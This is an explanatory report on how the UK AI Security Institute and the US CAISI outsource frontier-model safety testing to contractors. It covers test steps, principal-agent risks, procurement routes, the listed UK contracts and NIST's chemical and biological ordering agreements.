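# Outsourcing government AI model testing to contractors and third-party evaluators

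## What governments outsource when they test AI models

Several governments run public bodies that test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. These state testing institutes usually get outside help. They buy test questions from companies, borrow weapons scientists from national laboratories, and pay outside firms to run and grade the tests.

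The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It cannot compel developers to hand over their models, so it tests what they agree to show it.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In late September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. NIST's official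 page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre's 2026 agreements with developers use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

Those agreements are voluntary too. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, including in classified settings, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. But no one in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to act on CAISI's findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency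 we need* pointed out in July 2026.

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Act lets it demand documents and access to a model, evaluate the model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a developer that refuses.

### The steps of a model test

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2024, describes the institute's methods. It counts governments among the "third-party evaluators", meaning roughly anyone other than the developer. According to AISI, these evaluators can verify a company's claims about its own model, help the company improve its safeguards, and warn governments of what is coming. AISI also thought the science was too young for any such test to certify a model as safe. An institute that pays for a test therefore gets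 evidence that someone still has to interpret.

The table divides the work into nine steps. "Uplift" in the fourth row means how much better a person does a task with a model's help than without it.

| Step | Can a government buy it? | Usual supplier | What the government loses if it cannot check the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who might do harm, and by what route | In part; the most sensitive material stays inside government | Intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories, specialist consultancies | Assurance that the test concerns a real danger |
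| Test questions and tasks | Yes | Data companies, universities, subject consultants | Knowledge of whether the questions are correct, hard enough and new to the model |
| Human baselines: how people score on the same tasks | Yes | Recruitment firms, universities | The yardstick for the model's score |
| Laboratory studies, including uplift studies | Yes, but they are slow | Contract laboratories, universities | The link between answers on a screen and work at a bench |
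| Running the model | Yes | Cloud providers, evaluation companies | Proof of which version ran, on what settings, and who saw the data |
| Elicitation: drawing out the most the model can do | Yes | Evaluation companies, nonprofit evaluators | The difference between a weak model and a weak attempt |
| Grading | Yes | Expert graders, or an AI model with a marking scheme | Confidence in every score |
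| Interpretation | In part | National laboratories, policy researchers | Its own judgement of the risk |
| Published conclusion | Drafting help only | The institute itself | Anyone able to defend the claim in public |

The steps depend on one another, and most of them depend on the threat model. AISI reasoned that if the concern is an inexperienced person, the prompts should resemble what such a person would type, and evaluators might take them from recordings of inexperienced people at work. A supplier who never sees the threat model has to guess what it requires. But detailed threat models often contain highly sensitive information about how people could cause harm and who might do so, which is a good reason not to show them to suppliers.

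Grading is easier to check than most of the other tasks governments outsource. AISI has an AI model mark open-ended answers against schemes written by experts, and calibrates the model with marks from human experts. A bad marking scheme therefore causes thousands of answers to be marked wrongly, but an institute with one competent chemist can detect the problem by re-marking a sample.

Elicitation is harder. The tester may rewrite prompts, change the model's settings, give it software tools, train it further on similar tasks or try to break its safeguards. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker would. A tester who gets too little out of a model will understate its ability, while one who tunes prompts on the same tasks used in the final test will overstate it, and the final score may not reveal either mistake.

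Before AISI receives a model, it writes down the methods, the scoring rules and the form of the headline claims it expects to make, and has its research directors and external advisers review them. This practice helps an institute keep control of the later steps even if it buys the earlier ones, because the institute decides what would count as a finding before any supplier submits results.

### One chemistry test, four suppliers

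Different suppliers can handle different parts of a test. In a hypothetical case, an institute wants to know whether an unreleased model would help someone with a bachelor's degree in chemistry make a toxic compound. It has two chemists on staff and three weeks before the release, so it hires four suppliers.

A university consultancy writes 200 questions with marking schemes and has practising chemists answer them for comparison. A contract laboratory supplies an uplift study in which 40 volunteers tried to make a harmless stand-in compound, half with a model's help and half with an internet search. Such a study takes months, so the laboratory ran it in the spring on an earlier model from the same developer. An evaluation company connects to the new model, writes the prompts and collects the answers. A fourth firm recruits chemists to grade 300 of those answers and calibrate an automatic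 grader for the rest.

The model scores 55%, compared with 70% for the practising chemists. In the laboratory study, the volunteers with a model did no better than those with a search engine. The draft report concludes that the model offers novices little practical help.

Each supplier can defend its own part. The consultancy's chemistry is correct, but nobody gave it the threat model, so it wrote questions for professionals and its baseline describes the wrong people. The laboratory's study was sound but tested a different model. The evaluation company made the three attempts per question that its contract required, but it lost four days to a faulty connection and never tried training the model further. The graders followed a marking scheme that gave no credit for a correct answer by an unlisted route. No supplier had the documents needed to see all these problems together, or a duty to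 look for them. The institute made the claim about novices, and its two chemists would have had to compare four sets of documents to see that the evidence did not support it.

Substituting an older model is somewhat plausible, since AISI has itself considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one the developer will release. AISI said that how similar a proxy needs to be is an open scientific question.

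### Why the buyer may not notice

Economists would call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, gets another, the agent, to do something on its behalf. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does and has its own interests, such as winning the next contract or spending fewer hours for the same fee. A homeowner who cannot judge wiring has the same problem with an electrician, but bad wiring will probably trip a fuse eventually. A poor model test may give no such signal, because the tester will most likely find nothing, which is also the result of a good test on a harmless model.

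A test that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was thorough. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the ability is there, a thorough test has a 90% chance of finding it and a perfunctory test has a 40% chance. Neither test gives false alarms. If the thorough test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 4%. If the perfunctory test finds nothing, it falls only to about 20%. The two reports might read exactly alike, and an institute that cannot tell them apart does not know which of these risks it faces.

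The institute can narrow the gap by demanding complete logs of every run, holding back some test questions of its own, or paying a second team to attempt the same task. All three require staff who could have done a fair part of the work themselves, so outsourcing reduces the need for in-house expertise by less than it first appears to.

### What governments gain and what they pay for it

The case for outsourcing is mostly practical. Few people have working knowledge of chemical weapons, and many of them already work for a government laboratory or a defence contractor. A new recruit can wait months for a security clearance. Civil service pay also cannot match the equity that AI companies offer. According to Tom's Hardware, Collin Burns gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to run CAISI, and the administration pushed him out four days into the job. This is only one case,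 but it is unlikely to have helped recruitment.

The work also comes in bursts. AISI's lightest tests are automated and take one to two weeks, including the report. If they raise a concern, manual tests add another week or two. The most intensive tests, which use expert attackers and sometimes include uplift studies, can take several more weeks. An institute that employed enough chemists for its busiest month would have little work for them in other months.

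CAISI also has too little money to hire enough staff for full coverage. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put its allocation at $10 million a year in November 2026, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. Transformer had earlier counted about $15 million for the year, because it included half of a two-year loan, and reported that AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

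By outsourcing, the institute also gives up some control over confidential information. AISI uses code names for companies and individual tests, and limits each group of staff to what it needs to know. Every supplier adds more people with access. The risk is greater for AISI and CAISI than for the AI Office, because a developer whose secrets leak through a contractor can decline to share its next model with them.

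Outsourcing can also make tests less independent. AISI argued that outside tests often get their legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest. That argument is weaker if the company that wrote the questions or ran the model also earns money from the developer. Accountability can suffer as well. When Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped making its model reports public, it knew which agency was responsible, whereas a grading subcontractor answers to whoever signed its contract, and only for the grading.

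Work done inside government is not automatically independent, though. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. The centre still publishes some technical work, including NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, released on 24 November 2026. An outside evaluator with a right to publish might be a useful check on its government client.

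The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related argument about Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for judging the cyber abilities of AI models. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outsider is in a position to catch errors. The Federation proposes using federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as assessors, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. FFRDCs are privately run and government-sponsored, and they do not depend on developers' fees because their sponsors restrict their outside work. The Federation concedes that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but thinks this is manageable because the FFRDCs it names already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The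 proposal addresses the problem of money from developers but does less about an FFRDC's dependence on the government that sponsors it.

### Four kinds of relationship

How much of this a government can manage depends a good deal on the legal form of the arrangement.

Under a paid contract, the government specifies what it wants and the supplier must deliver it. The contract can require logs, bar the supplier from working for developers during the test, and reserve the government's right to publish. This arrangement gives the government the most control, provided it knows what to specify. In the invented case above, the supplier met the contract's requirements by making three attempts per question, because that was the number specified.

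A grant pays for work that serves a public purpose, and the recipient has much more say in what it does than a contractor would. In US law, the distinction depends on whether the government mainly wants to acquire something for its own use or to support someone else's activity. In 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre on how to test and evaluate AI, which resembles a grant in this respect, whatever its exact legal form. Grants suit the slow work of inventing better tests, but they are a poor way to get a particular model tested by a deadline.

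In an unpaid research agreement, the two sides pool staff, facilities and knowledge. The usual American form is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, under which a federal laboratory may contribute people and equipment but may not give the partner money. CAISI has had one with the nonprofit OpenMined since March 2026 to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Another, with the company Scale AI, produced a set of 600 chemistry questions, and government experts advised on their scope (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Such agreements suit a centre with CAISI's budget, but a partner that covers its own costs has its own reasons for taking part, and the government has no fee to withhold if it dislikes the result.

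In the last arrangement, a developer hires an outside evaluator and officials rely on its reports, without any agreement between the government and the evaluator. American policy has moved some way in this direction. In December 2026, the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further and have CAISI license and oversee such auditors, though developers would not have to follow their recommendations. Licensing would give the government some control over who may audit, but the developer would still choose an auditor from the approved list and pay for the audit, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has to keep its client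 satisfied.

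## The UK institute's evaluation suppliers

AISI buys through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs the contracts and announces them on two government websites, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender. Between January 2024 and August 2025, DSIT signed at least fifteen contracts to provide AISI with tests of AI models, or with the volunteers, research and administration needed for such tests. Their listed values, set at signature or after a later amendment, total about £20.5 million, but the sums DSIT eventually paid may differ.

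### What AISI has bought

The first purchases were small and quick. In January 2024, DSIT hired FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, for what the award notice called "tool-enabled bio evals", presumably tests that let a model use scientific software to work on biology problems. The work ran for eight weeks, according to the dates in DSIT's companion notice of January 2024. That July, Deloitte won a contract for automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software can give to a model and mark. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) called for a suite covering the full range of relevant chemistry and biology abilities.

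A month later DSIT paid for laboratory work. Under DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), Imperial College Projects, a company owned by Imperial College London, would run a randomised controlled trial. People with different amounts of biology training would be assigned at random to attempt a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a leading AI model or a human expert. If people with the model do slightly better than people with a search engine, the expert group helps AISI interpret that result by showing how far they fall short of people with a human tutor.

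The chemistry contract that Deloitte won in February 2025 was broader. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte would write questions or tasks, draw up the marking schemes, recruit experts to attempt the questions for comparison, have experts grade the models' answers, and support AISI's uplift studies. Using one supplier for all of this makes mismatched parts, like those in the previous section's invented case, less likely. But the firm that writes the questions also recruits the experts most likely to notice a bad one. DSIT expected about 9% of the contract, for the wet-laboratory studies, to go to a subcontractor. AISI promised Deloitte detailed guidance for each deliverable.

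For cyber tests, AISI first used Pattern Labs, an American security company since renamed Irregular. DSIT hired it without competition in early 2024 for a cyber evaluation, an analysis of safeguards and advice, according to DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024). A year later AISI was buying cyber ranges, imitation computer networks where an AI agent can attempt a whole attack without harming anyone. Hack The Box, which runs online hacking exercises, was to supply ranges modelled on critical national infrastructure, and SpecOpsInc, of Seattle, was to supply one modelled on a business network.

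DSIT's March 2025 notice for Hack The Box and its June 2025 notice for SpecOpsInc list requirements in nearly the same words. Each range had to work with Inspect, AISI's platform for running tests. For each task, the supplier had to provide a working solution, an automatic grader, human results for comparison and an estimate of the skill required. It could not try the tasks on any model that keeps logs, presumably because a developer might then see the tasks or train on them. A working solution lets AISI rule out an impossible task as the reason a model failed. An institute with a few good engineers can check all of these things at delivery, which partly solves the problem of a supplier knowing more than its customer.

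AISI also hired RAND Europe, a policy research organisation, to study how much models help human hackers. RAND was to design and run these uplift studies around the cyber threats AISI had prioritised. DSIT's March 2025 notice on RAND doesn't describe those threats further. RAND would almost certainly have needed to learn something about AISI's threat models to do this work.

The largest cyber contract went to Rethink Priorities UK, part of a nonprofit research group. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) listed it at £5 million. DSIT scored bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value. Its public description of the work, "high quality research and evaluations" to support decision-makers, is too general to show what Rethink Priorities agreed to deliver.

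DSIT hired Faculty, a London AI company, for an earlier step. According to DSIT's November 2024 notice, Faculty would map the safeguards of selected closed-source AI systems and the ways an attacker might get around them. AISI would put the results directly into its own threat models, so an error by Faculty could affect every later test built on those models.

Many of these studies need volunteers, and AISI has repeatedly used Prolific, a company that recruits people online for research. The first contract, a direct award for £220,000 in January 2024, appears on Contracts Finder (2024). DSIT's January 2025 notice on Prolific listed a second at £1 million. Four months into that contract, DSIT raised its value to £1.4 million, explaining in *prj_4673* (2025) that it could not move technical studies to another supplier halfway through.

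In August 2025 Prolific won a third contract, worth £5 million, against one other bidder. In its September 2025 notice, DSIT envisaged about 20 uplift studies, averaging 200 participants for roughly four hours each, or some 16,000 participant-hours in total. It also envisaged 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants. AISI could not have organised this with its own staff. It has also found that leaving a supplier is awkward once studies are running.

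Two more contracts paid companies to help AISI obtain tests from others. Smarter Society administered a fund for outside evaluations, according to an October 2025 DSIT notice. The consultancy Capgemini became a "Strategic Business Partner" for an effort to contract evaluation developers, according to a January 2025 DSIT notice.

The table lists all fifteen contracts. The wait is the number of days from the bid deadline to the start of the contract, where DSIT published both dates.

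| Supplier | Task | Listed value | Contract dates | Route and wait | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific Academic | Volunteers for an uplift study | £220,000 | 24 Jan to 11 Mar 2024 | Direct award | Contracts Finder, Jan 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber tests, safeguards analysis, advice | £293,151, raised from £195,434 | 1 Feb to 25 Apr 2024 | Direct award | DSIT, Feb 2024 |
| FutureHouse | Biology tests with tools | £235,084 | 5 Feb to 1 Apr 2024 | Direct award | DSIT, Jan 2024 |
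| Deloitte | Automated chemistry and biology benchmarks | £400,000 | Signed 2 Jul 2024 | Call-off | DSIT, Jul 2024 |
| Imperial College Projects | Laboratory uplift trial | £210,281 | Signed 6 Aug 2024 | Call-off | DSIT, Aug 2024 |
| Smarter Society | Running the evaluation fund | £2.3m | 21 Oct 2024 to 31 Mar 2025 | Call-off, 12 days | DSIT, Oct 2025 |
| Faculty | Map of safeguards and attacks | £298,630 | 11 Nov 2024 to 31 Mar 2025 | Call-off, 56 days | DSIT, Nov 2024 |
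| Capgemini | Partner for contracting test developers | £1.875m | 19 Dec 2024 to 31 Mar 2025 | Call-off, 37 days | DSIT, Jan 2025 |
| Hack The Box | Infrastructure cyber ranges | £590,500 | 2 Jan to 30 Jun 2025 | Call-off, 90 days | DSIT, Mar 2025 |
| RAND Europe | Cyber uplift studies | £692,955 | 23 Jan to 22 Oct 2025 | Call-off, 153 days | DSIT, Mar 2025 |
| Prolific | Volunteers and platform | £1.4m, raised from £1m | 23 Jan 2025 to 23 Jan 2026 | Restricted tender, 37 days | DSIT, May 2025 |
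| Deloitte | Chemistry tests, grading, uplift support | £950,000 | Signed 10 Feb 2025 | Open tender, 150 days to signature | DSIT, Feb 2025 |
| SpecOpsInc | Business-network cyber ranges | £999,600 | 13 Mar to 30 Apr 2025 | Call-off, 83 days | DSIT, Jun 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Cyber and autonomy research and tests | £5m, first estimated at £2.5m | Signed 1 Jul 2025 | Call-off | DSIT, Jul 2025 |
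| Prolific | Volunteers and platform | £5m | Signed 21 Aug 2025 | Call-off | DSIT, Sep 2025 |

Some of these figures are less reliable than they appear. DSIT did not explain why the value of the Rethink Priorities contract doubled from its first estimate. It advertised the Smarter Society contract with a range of £0 to £5.3 million and awarded it at £2.3 million. DSIT's amended 2024 notice for the Pattern Labs contract gives the new value of £293,151 in one place but the old value in the award details. DSIT also withdrew a 2024 duplicate of the Faculty notice that put the top of the price range at £600,000 instead of £900,000.

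The contracts can be hard to find. DSIT titled the FutureHouse award "235084" and the largest Prolific award "5000000", apparently entering the price in the title field, so a title search for "AI safety" would miss both.

### How a purchase works

In an open tender, anyone may bid. DSIT publishes the task, an estimated value and a deadline. Suppliers submit full proposals, officials score them against published criteria, and DSIT signs with the winner and announces the award. For the chemistry contract, DSIT opened the competition on 13 August 2024 and closed it on 13 September (*AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, 2024). Three suppliers bid. Bidders had to keep their offers open for three months, but DSIT did not sign with Deloitte until 10 February 2025, almost two months after that period ended. Unless DSIT had agreed an extension, Deloitte could presumably have withdrawn or asked for more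 money.

In a restricted tender, DSIT first screens suppliers, then invites those that pass to bid. It used this procedure for Prolific's second contract and for a £3 million research contract with Frontier Economics, a consultancy.

Most of AISI's purchases used a dynamic purchasing system, a standing electronic list of approved suppliers for one kind of work. A supplier that meets the conditions can join at any time. The Crown Commercial Service, a central government buying body, set up the two lists AISI used, one for AI and one for research. When AISI needs something, DSIT sends the requirement to the listed suppliers that offer it, compares their bids and signs an order, known as a call-off, with the winner.

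Much of the paperwork already exists by then. One order form that DSIT used under the AI list attaches standard schedules on pricing, security, transparency reports and handover at the end of the contract, and excludes the supplier's own terms. DSIT therefore has less to negotiate each time.

DSIT does not have to advertise a call-off publicly, which makes the award notices easy to misread. It recorded the Rethink Priorities contract as an award without a published call for competition, but eighteen suppliers bid, thirteen of them small or medium-sized firms. Far fewer suppliers bid for specialised work, with four bidding for the biology benchmarks and two for the laboratory trial. If both bidders for the trial had done poor work, AISI would have had few alternatives.

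DSIT made separate direct awards, which skip competition, to Pattern Labs and FutureHouse. Its legal ground was that, for technical reasons, nobody else could supply the service, but it did not publish those reasons. They may well have been good in early 2024, when few companies had tested a frontier model. By the autumn, however, DSIT was holding competitions for cyber ranges, so the argument would probably have become harder to make for cyber work.

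### How fast the routes are

A dynamic purchasing system is meant to be quick, but only some of AISI's call-offs were. Smarter Society started 12 days after bids closed, Capgemini started 37 days after its 12 November 2024 deadline, and Faculty started 56 days after its 16 September deadline. RAND Europe's cyber studies started 153 days after bids closed, a slightly longer gap than for the chemistry contract, which went through an open tender. The median gap was 56 days across the seven AISI call-offs for which DSIT published both dates, including one in 2026 that did not involve testing models.

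These counts leave out the time before the deadline, when officials write the requirement and suppliers prepare their bids. For the chemistry tender, the bidding period added 31 days, which makes about six months from advertisement to signature. The counts also combine the wait for a decision with the wait for the contract to start. DSIT chose SpecOpsInc within three weeks of the deadline, but the contract did not start for another 62 days. Hack The Box waited 69 days for a decision, and its contract started three weeks later. DSIT gave no reasons in either case, though holidays, security checks and disagreements over terms are all plausible.

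Even the shorter waits are long compared with AISI's lightest model tests, which take one or two weeks. AISI therefore usually cannot wait for a new model to arrive before buying the tests it needs, and has to guess months ahead which abilities will matter. A call-off can help if the guess was slightly wrong, but after a wait as long as RAND's, the question might no longer be of interest.

AISI also saves time by signing a general contract first and choosing the projects later. Under its two-year contract with Frontier Economics, it orders each project through a separate statement of work. DSIT's January 2025 notice on the firm described the ideal supplier as one that had already built up knowledge of AISI's work. The contract is not in the table because it covers research in general. It should spare AISI from explaining its work to a new supplier every few months, but it also means that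 some of the understanding AISI pays for builds up outside the institute.

### Contracts that end on 31 March

The British government's financial year ends on 31 March, and a department cannot freely carry unspent money into the next one. Three of the contracts in the table, those with Smarter Society, Faculty and Capgemini, ended on 31 March 2025. DSIT had listed them at almost £4.5 million in total.

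When a contract's end date is fixed, each day of delay in signing leaves one less day for the work. Faculty had 140 days. It would have had 159 if DSIT had started Faculty's contract as promptly as Capgemini's. Capgemini had 102 days, including Christmas, for a £1.875 million contract, or roughly £18,000 a day.

Smarter Society's 161 days allow more time, but an evaluation fund has a lot to do. Suppose inviting proposals, choosing among them and signing contracts took three weeks each. The winners would then have about fourteen weeks to write the tests, try them on people and correct them. That might be enough for a set of multiple-choice questions, but it would be very tight for a laboratory study, and any study that failed in February could not be repeated before the money ran out.

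The deadline probably also makes the work harder to check. If several suppliers deliver in the last fortnight of March, AISI has to check everything at once, and some errors will turn up only after the contracts have ended. A sensible buyer would hold back part of the payment or keep the right to request corrections, and AISI may have done so.

DSIT could have avoided this, because it can commit money across two financial years when the work needs it. RAND Europe had nine months for its uplift studies, Hack The Box had six for its ranges, and both contracts ran past the end of March. The wide price ranges on the Smarter Society and Capgemini contracts suggest that, in autumn 2024, DSIT may have had money to commit before the financial year ended and not yet decided what to spend it on. That would explain the dates, though DSIT never gave this as the reason.

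SpecOpsInc's contract ended a month later than these but had the tightest schedule. The company had 48 days to deliver a realistic business network, tasks, solutions, graders and human comparisons for nearly £1 million. Unless it began before the official start date, it must have adapted existing material. That isn't necessarily a problem, but AISI would want to know whether anyone had already shown the material to a model.

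### Buying tests through an intermediary

Through the evaluation fund, AISI sought outside tests, which DSIT wrote were needed "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite", and research on how models refuse harmful requests and how users get around the refusals. Smarter Society had the contract to administer the fund. A university group or a two-person company with one good test might never join a government purchasing list, and an administrator can perhaps deal with such suppliers faster than a department can. AISI would also have one contract to manage instead of dozens.

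When an author is hired this way, AISI has a contract with the administrator, and the administrator has a separate one with the author. AISI can demand logs, corrections or a declaration of the author's other clients only if the administrator wrote those duties into the author's contract.

If AISI buys a 200-question biology test directly and later finds that 30 of the listed answers are wrong, it can call the author and point to the contract. With an administrator in between, it has to ask the administrator to ask the author. By then the administrator's contract may have ended, and perhaps the author's too. The author may also never have learned why AISI wanted the test, because the administrator did not know or could not pass on the threat model.

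How much this mattered in practice depends on facts missing from DSIT's notice. If AISI's researchers chose the tests and spoke to the authors directly, Smarter Society may have done little more than handle the contracts and payments. If Smarter Society chose the tests, AISI delegated much more. DSIT also did not publish how the £2.3 million was split between Smarter Society's fee and payments to authors.

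Capgemini's role is even less clear. DSIT linked the company to "contracting a series of partners" to develop evaluations, and to consultancy with the AI market. Capgemini may have hired those partners itself or only helped AISI find them.

The extra layer makes the arrangement harder to see from outside. DSIT published the Smarter Society award on 9 October 2025, more than six months after the contract had ended, and named no test authors. A member of Parliament trying to find out who was writing AISI's tests during the winter of 2024 could not have found either the administrator or the test authors on Contracts Finder.

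### The £19.5 million plan

In January 2025 DSIT proposed a tidier arrangement in an early market notice, *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025). Departments use these notices to describe what they are thinking of buying and to invite suppliers' comments before any competition starts, without committing to anything. DSIT was considering a framework, an agreement that would settle the main terms with several suppliers in advance and let AISI place individual orders with them later. DSIT estimated the total at £19.5 million over three years.

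The framework would have covered almost everything in the table. DSIT wanted suppliers for chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, safeguards, autonomous systems and study participants. It also wanted them for criminal misuse, persuasion, the wider effects of AI on society, and models that handle images and sound. Suppliers would hold sensitive official material, so DSIT planned to set security conditions in the framework. With several suppliers under agreed terms, AISI might also have had an alternative when one performed badly.

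DSIT planned to meet interested suppliers online on 6 February and expected to publish the tender on 1 May 2025. It does not appear to have published it, although it may have done so under another title. In July and August it signed the £5 million contracts with Rethink Priorities and Prolific through the existing AI list. Both covered work that DSIT had meant to buy through the framework, and together they came to just over half of the framework's estimated value. AISI therefore moved towards fewer and larger agreements, but each was with one supplier. This is simpler to run than a framework, but it leaves AISI more exposed if the supplier performs poorly.

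### New procurement rules and the 2026 awards

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025. It kept the open tender but replaced the restricted procedure and several others with a "competitive flexible procedure", whose stages the buyer designs. For new lists, it replaced dynamic purchasing systems with dynamic markets, which work in a broadly similar way. Existing lists could still be used for a time under the old rules, so DSIT could place the Rethink Priorities and Prolific call-offs that summer.

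The Act made more difference to direct awards, because a department now has to publish a transparency notice before it signs one. DSIT published one in April 2025 for a direct award to an organisation that would employ the people producing the International AI Safety Report (DSIT's *International Resource* (2025)). For a short contract with Avella Security to continue security and programme support at AISI, DSIT published the transparency notice on 16 June 2026, the award notice on 22 June and the contract details on 6 July, according to its 2026 purchase record. Outsiders could at least learn of this award while it was happening, whereas DSIT published the Pattern Labs award notice eight days after that contract began.

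The new rules have not yet replaced the old supplier lists. In January 2026, 31 days after bids closed, RAND Europe began a £348,959 call-off from a dynamic purchasing system to develop ways of monitoring the risks of AI in critical infrastructure (DSIT's January 2026 notice). The work is close to AISI's testing but does not include testing a model. In February, DSIT also contracted for a Centre for AI Measurement to develop new tools for testing AI systems, especially highly capable ones. The centre may eventually help AISI, though DSIT does not present it as part of the institute (*Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The £5 million contracts from the previous summer may be meeting much of AISI's demand for tests in 2026, but DSIT published no end date for either.

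### Grants for evaluation research

AISI also pays for evaluation work through grants. DSIT announced the Challenge Fund in March 2025 (DSIT's March 2025 notice) and again that July, offering £50,000 to £200,000 per project to researchers anywhere in the world. The fund covered new evaluations, along with other tools and ways of reducing risk. In its July 2025 notice, DSIT listed AISI's priority areas as a guide but also invited proposals on other subjects.

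The largest grant would nearly have paid for Imperial's laboratory trial, so the sums are big enough for serious studies.

The timetable was slow, though. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, and DSIT listed 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date, so the date may be a placeholder. If work did start then, eight months after applications closed, researchers who applied with an idea for testing the models of mid-2025 would have begun after developers had replaced most of those models.

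## The US ordering agreement for chemical and biological tests

In August 2025, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, signed basic ordering agreements with five organisations for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. This gave CAISI something close to the framework that AISI had planned earlier that year, with suppliers ready to take orders for tests on agreed terms. The agreements have a $3 million ceiling but did not commit NIST to spending any of it.

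NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced the winners. Battelle Memorial Institute, of Columbus, Ohio, is a large nonprofit research organisation that helps run several national laboratories. Deloitte Consulting belongs to the same network as the Deloitte firm that writes chemistry tests for AISI. Frontier Design Group is a small firm in Alexandria, Virginia. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote a widely used test of models' knowledge of virology. Signature Science, of Austin, Texas, is a scientific consultancy owned by the Southwest Research Institute.

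### What NIST asked for

NIST gave its most detailed description of the work in a market-research notice before the competition began, with responses due on 13 November 2024. It amended the statement of work in May 2025, so the signed agreements may differ from that description.

In the notice, NIST described six kinds of work, and a supplier had to offer at least one:

- sets of questions and answers for automated tests
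- red-teaming, in which experts play the part of an attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model
- laboratory uplift studies that use harmless stand-in tasks
- tests of particular models before and after release
- new test methods, including automated benchmarks based on the results of uplift studies
- methods for testing how well models design biological molecules or organisms, including models built specially for chemistry or biology.

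The fifth item could save CAISI a lot of money, because rerunning a question set costs little. If scores on some set of questions reliably predicted how much a model helps people with laboratory work, CAISI could run those questions on every new model and reserve laboratory tests for models with worrying scores.

NIST also listed the abilities it wanted suppliers to measure, including proposing new chemical or biological agents, writing laboratory protocols, troubleshooting experiments and getting around existing biosecurity measures. The last item covered any other action that might help someone develop, make or use such an agent. This wording was broad enough that NIST could, without running a new competition, order a test of an ability nobody had thought of in 2024.

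The notice is less clear about whom the tests should represent. NIST wanted uplift studies of people "of various sophistication levels" doing biological or chemical tasks, but it defined an uplift study as one in which non-experts attempt biological tasks. A supplier could reasonably have planned either study. A similar gap left the invented institute in the first section with a baseline for the wrong people, so NIST would need to specify the participants in each order.

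Suppliers also needed experience assessing the chemical or biological capabilities of frontier models. Experience evaluating AI for healthcare or drug development didn't count. Few organisations would have qualified in late 2024, and many of those had probably gained their experience by working for AI developers. SecureBio, for example, also licenses its tests to several developers, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

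The suppliers may do most of this work where CAISI cannot observe it. Signature Science (2025) said it would work from its own sites in Texas and Virginia, although NIST's award notice lists the place of performance as Gaithersburg, Maryland, where NIST is based. CAISI therefore needs its own biologists to judge the results. When NIST advertised for people to evaluate biological AI models, it cited a "severe shortage of candidates", which lets it hire without the usual competitive process. The job overlaps with the last of the six tasks, so CAISI seems to want some of this expertise on staff as well as under contract.

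### How a basic ordering agreement works

A basic ordering agreement sets the terms for any purchases the government later makes under it. It describes the services, how the two sides will set prices and how the government will place orders, but it isn't a contract to buy anything. GSA, the federal government's central purchasing agency, reminds suppliers under one of its own agreements that signing it is neither a contract award nor a promise of orders (GSA, 2025).

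When CAISI wants a test, NIST writes an order that states the work, the price and the deadline. The order becomes a binding contract once the supplier accepts it or starts work. If CAISI wants 300 questions on troubleshooting laboratory work, for example, NIST can send a specification to the suppliers, compare their prices and approaches, and place an order with one. If NIST never sends a specification, the suppliers earn nothing and have no claim against the government.

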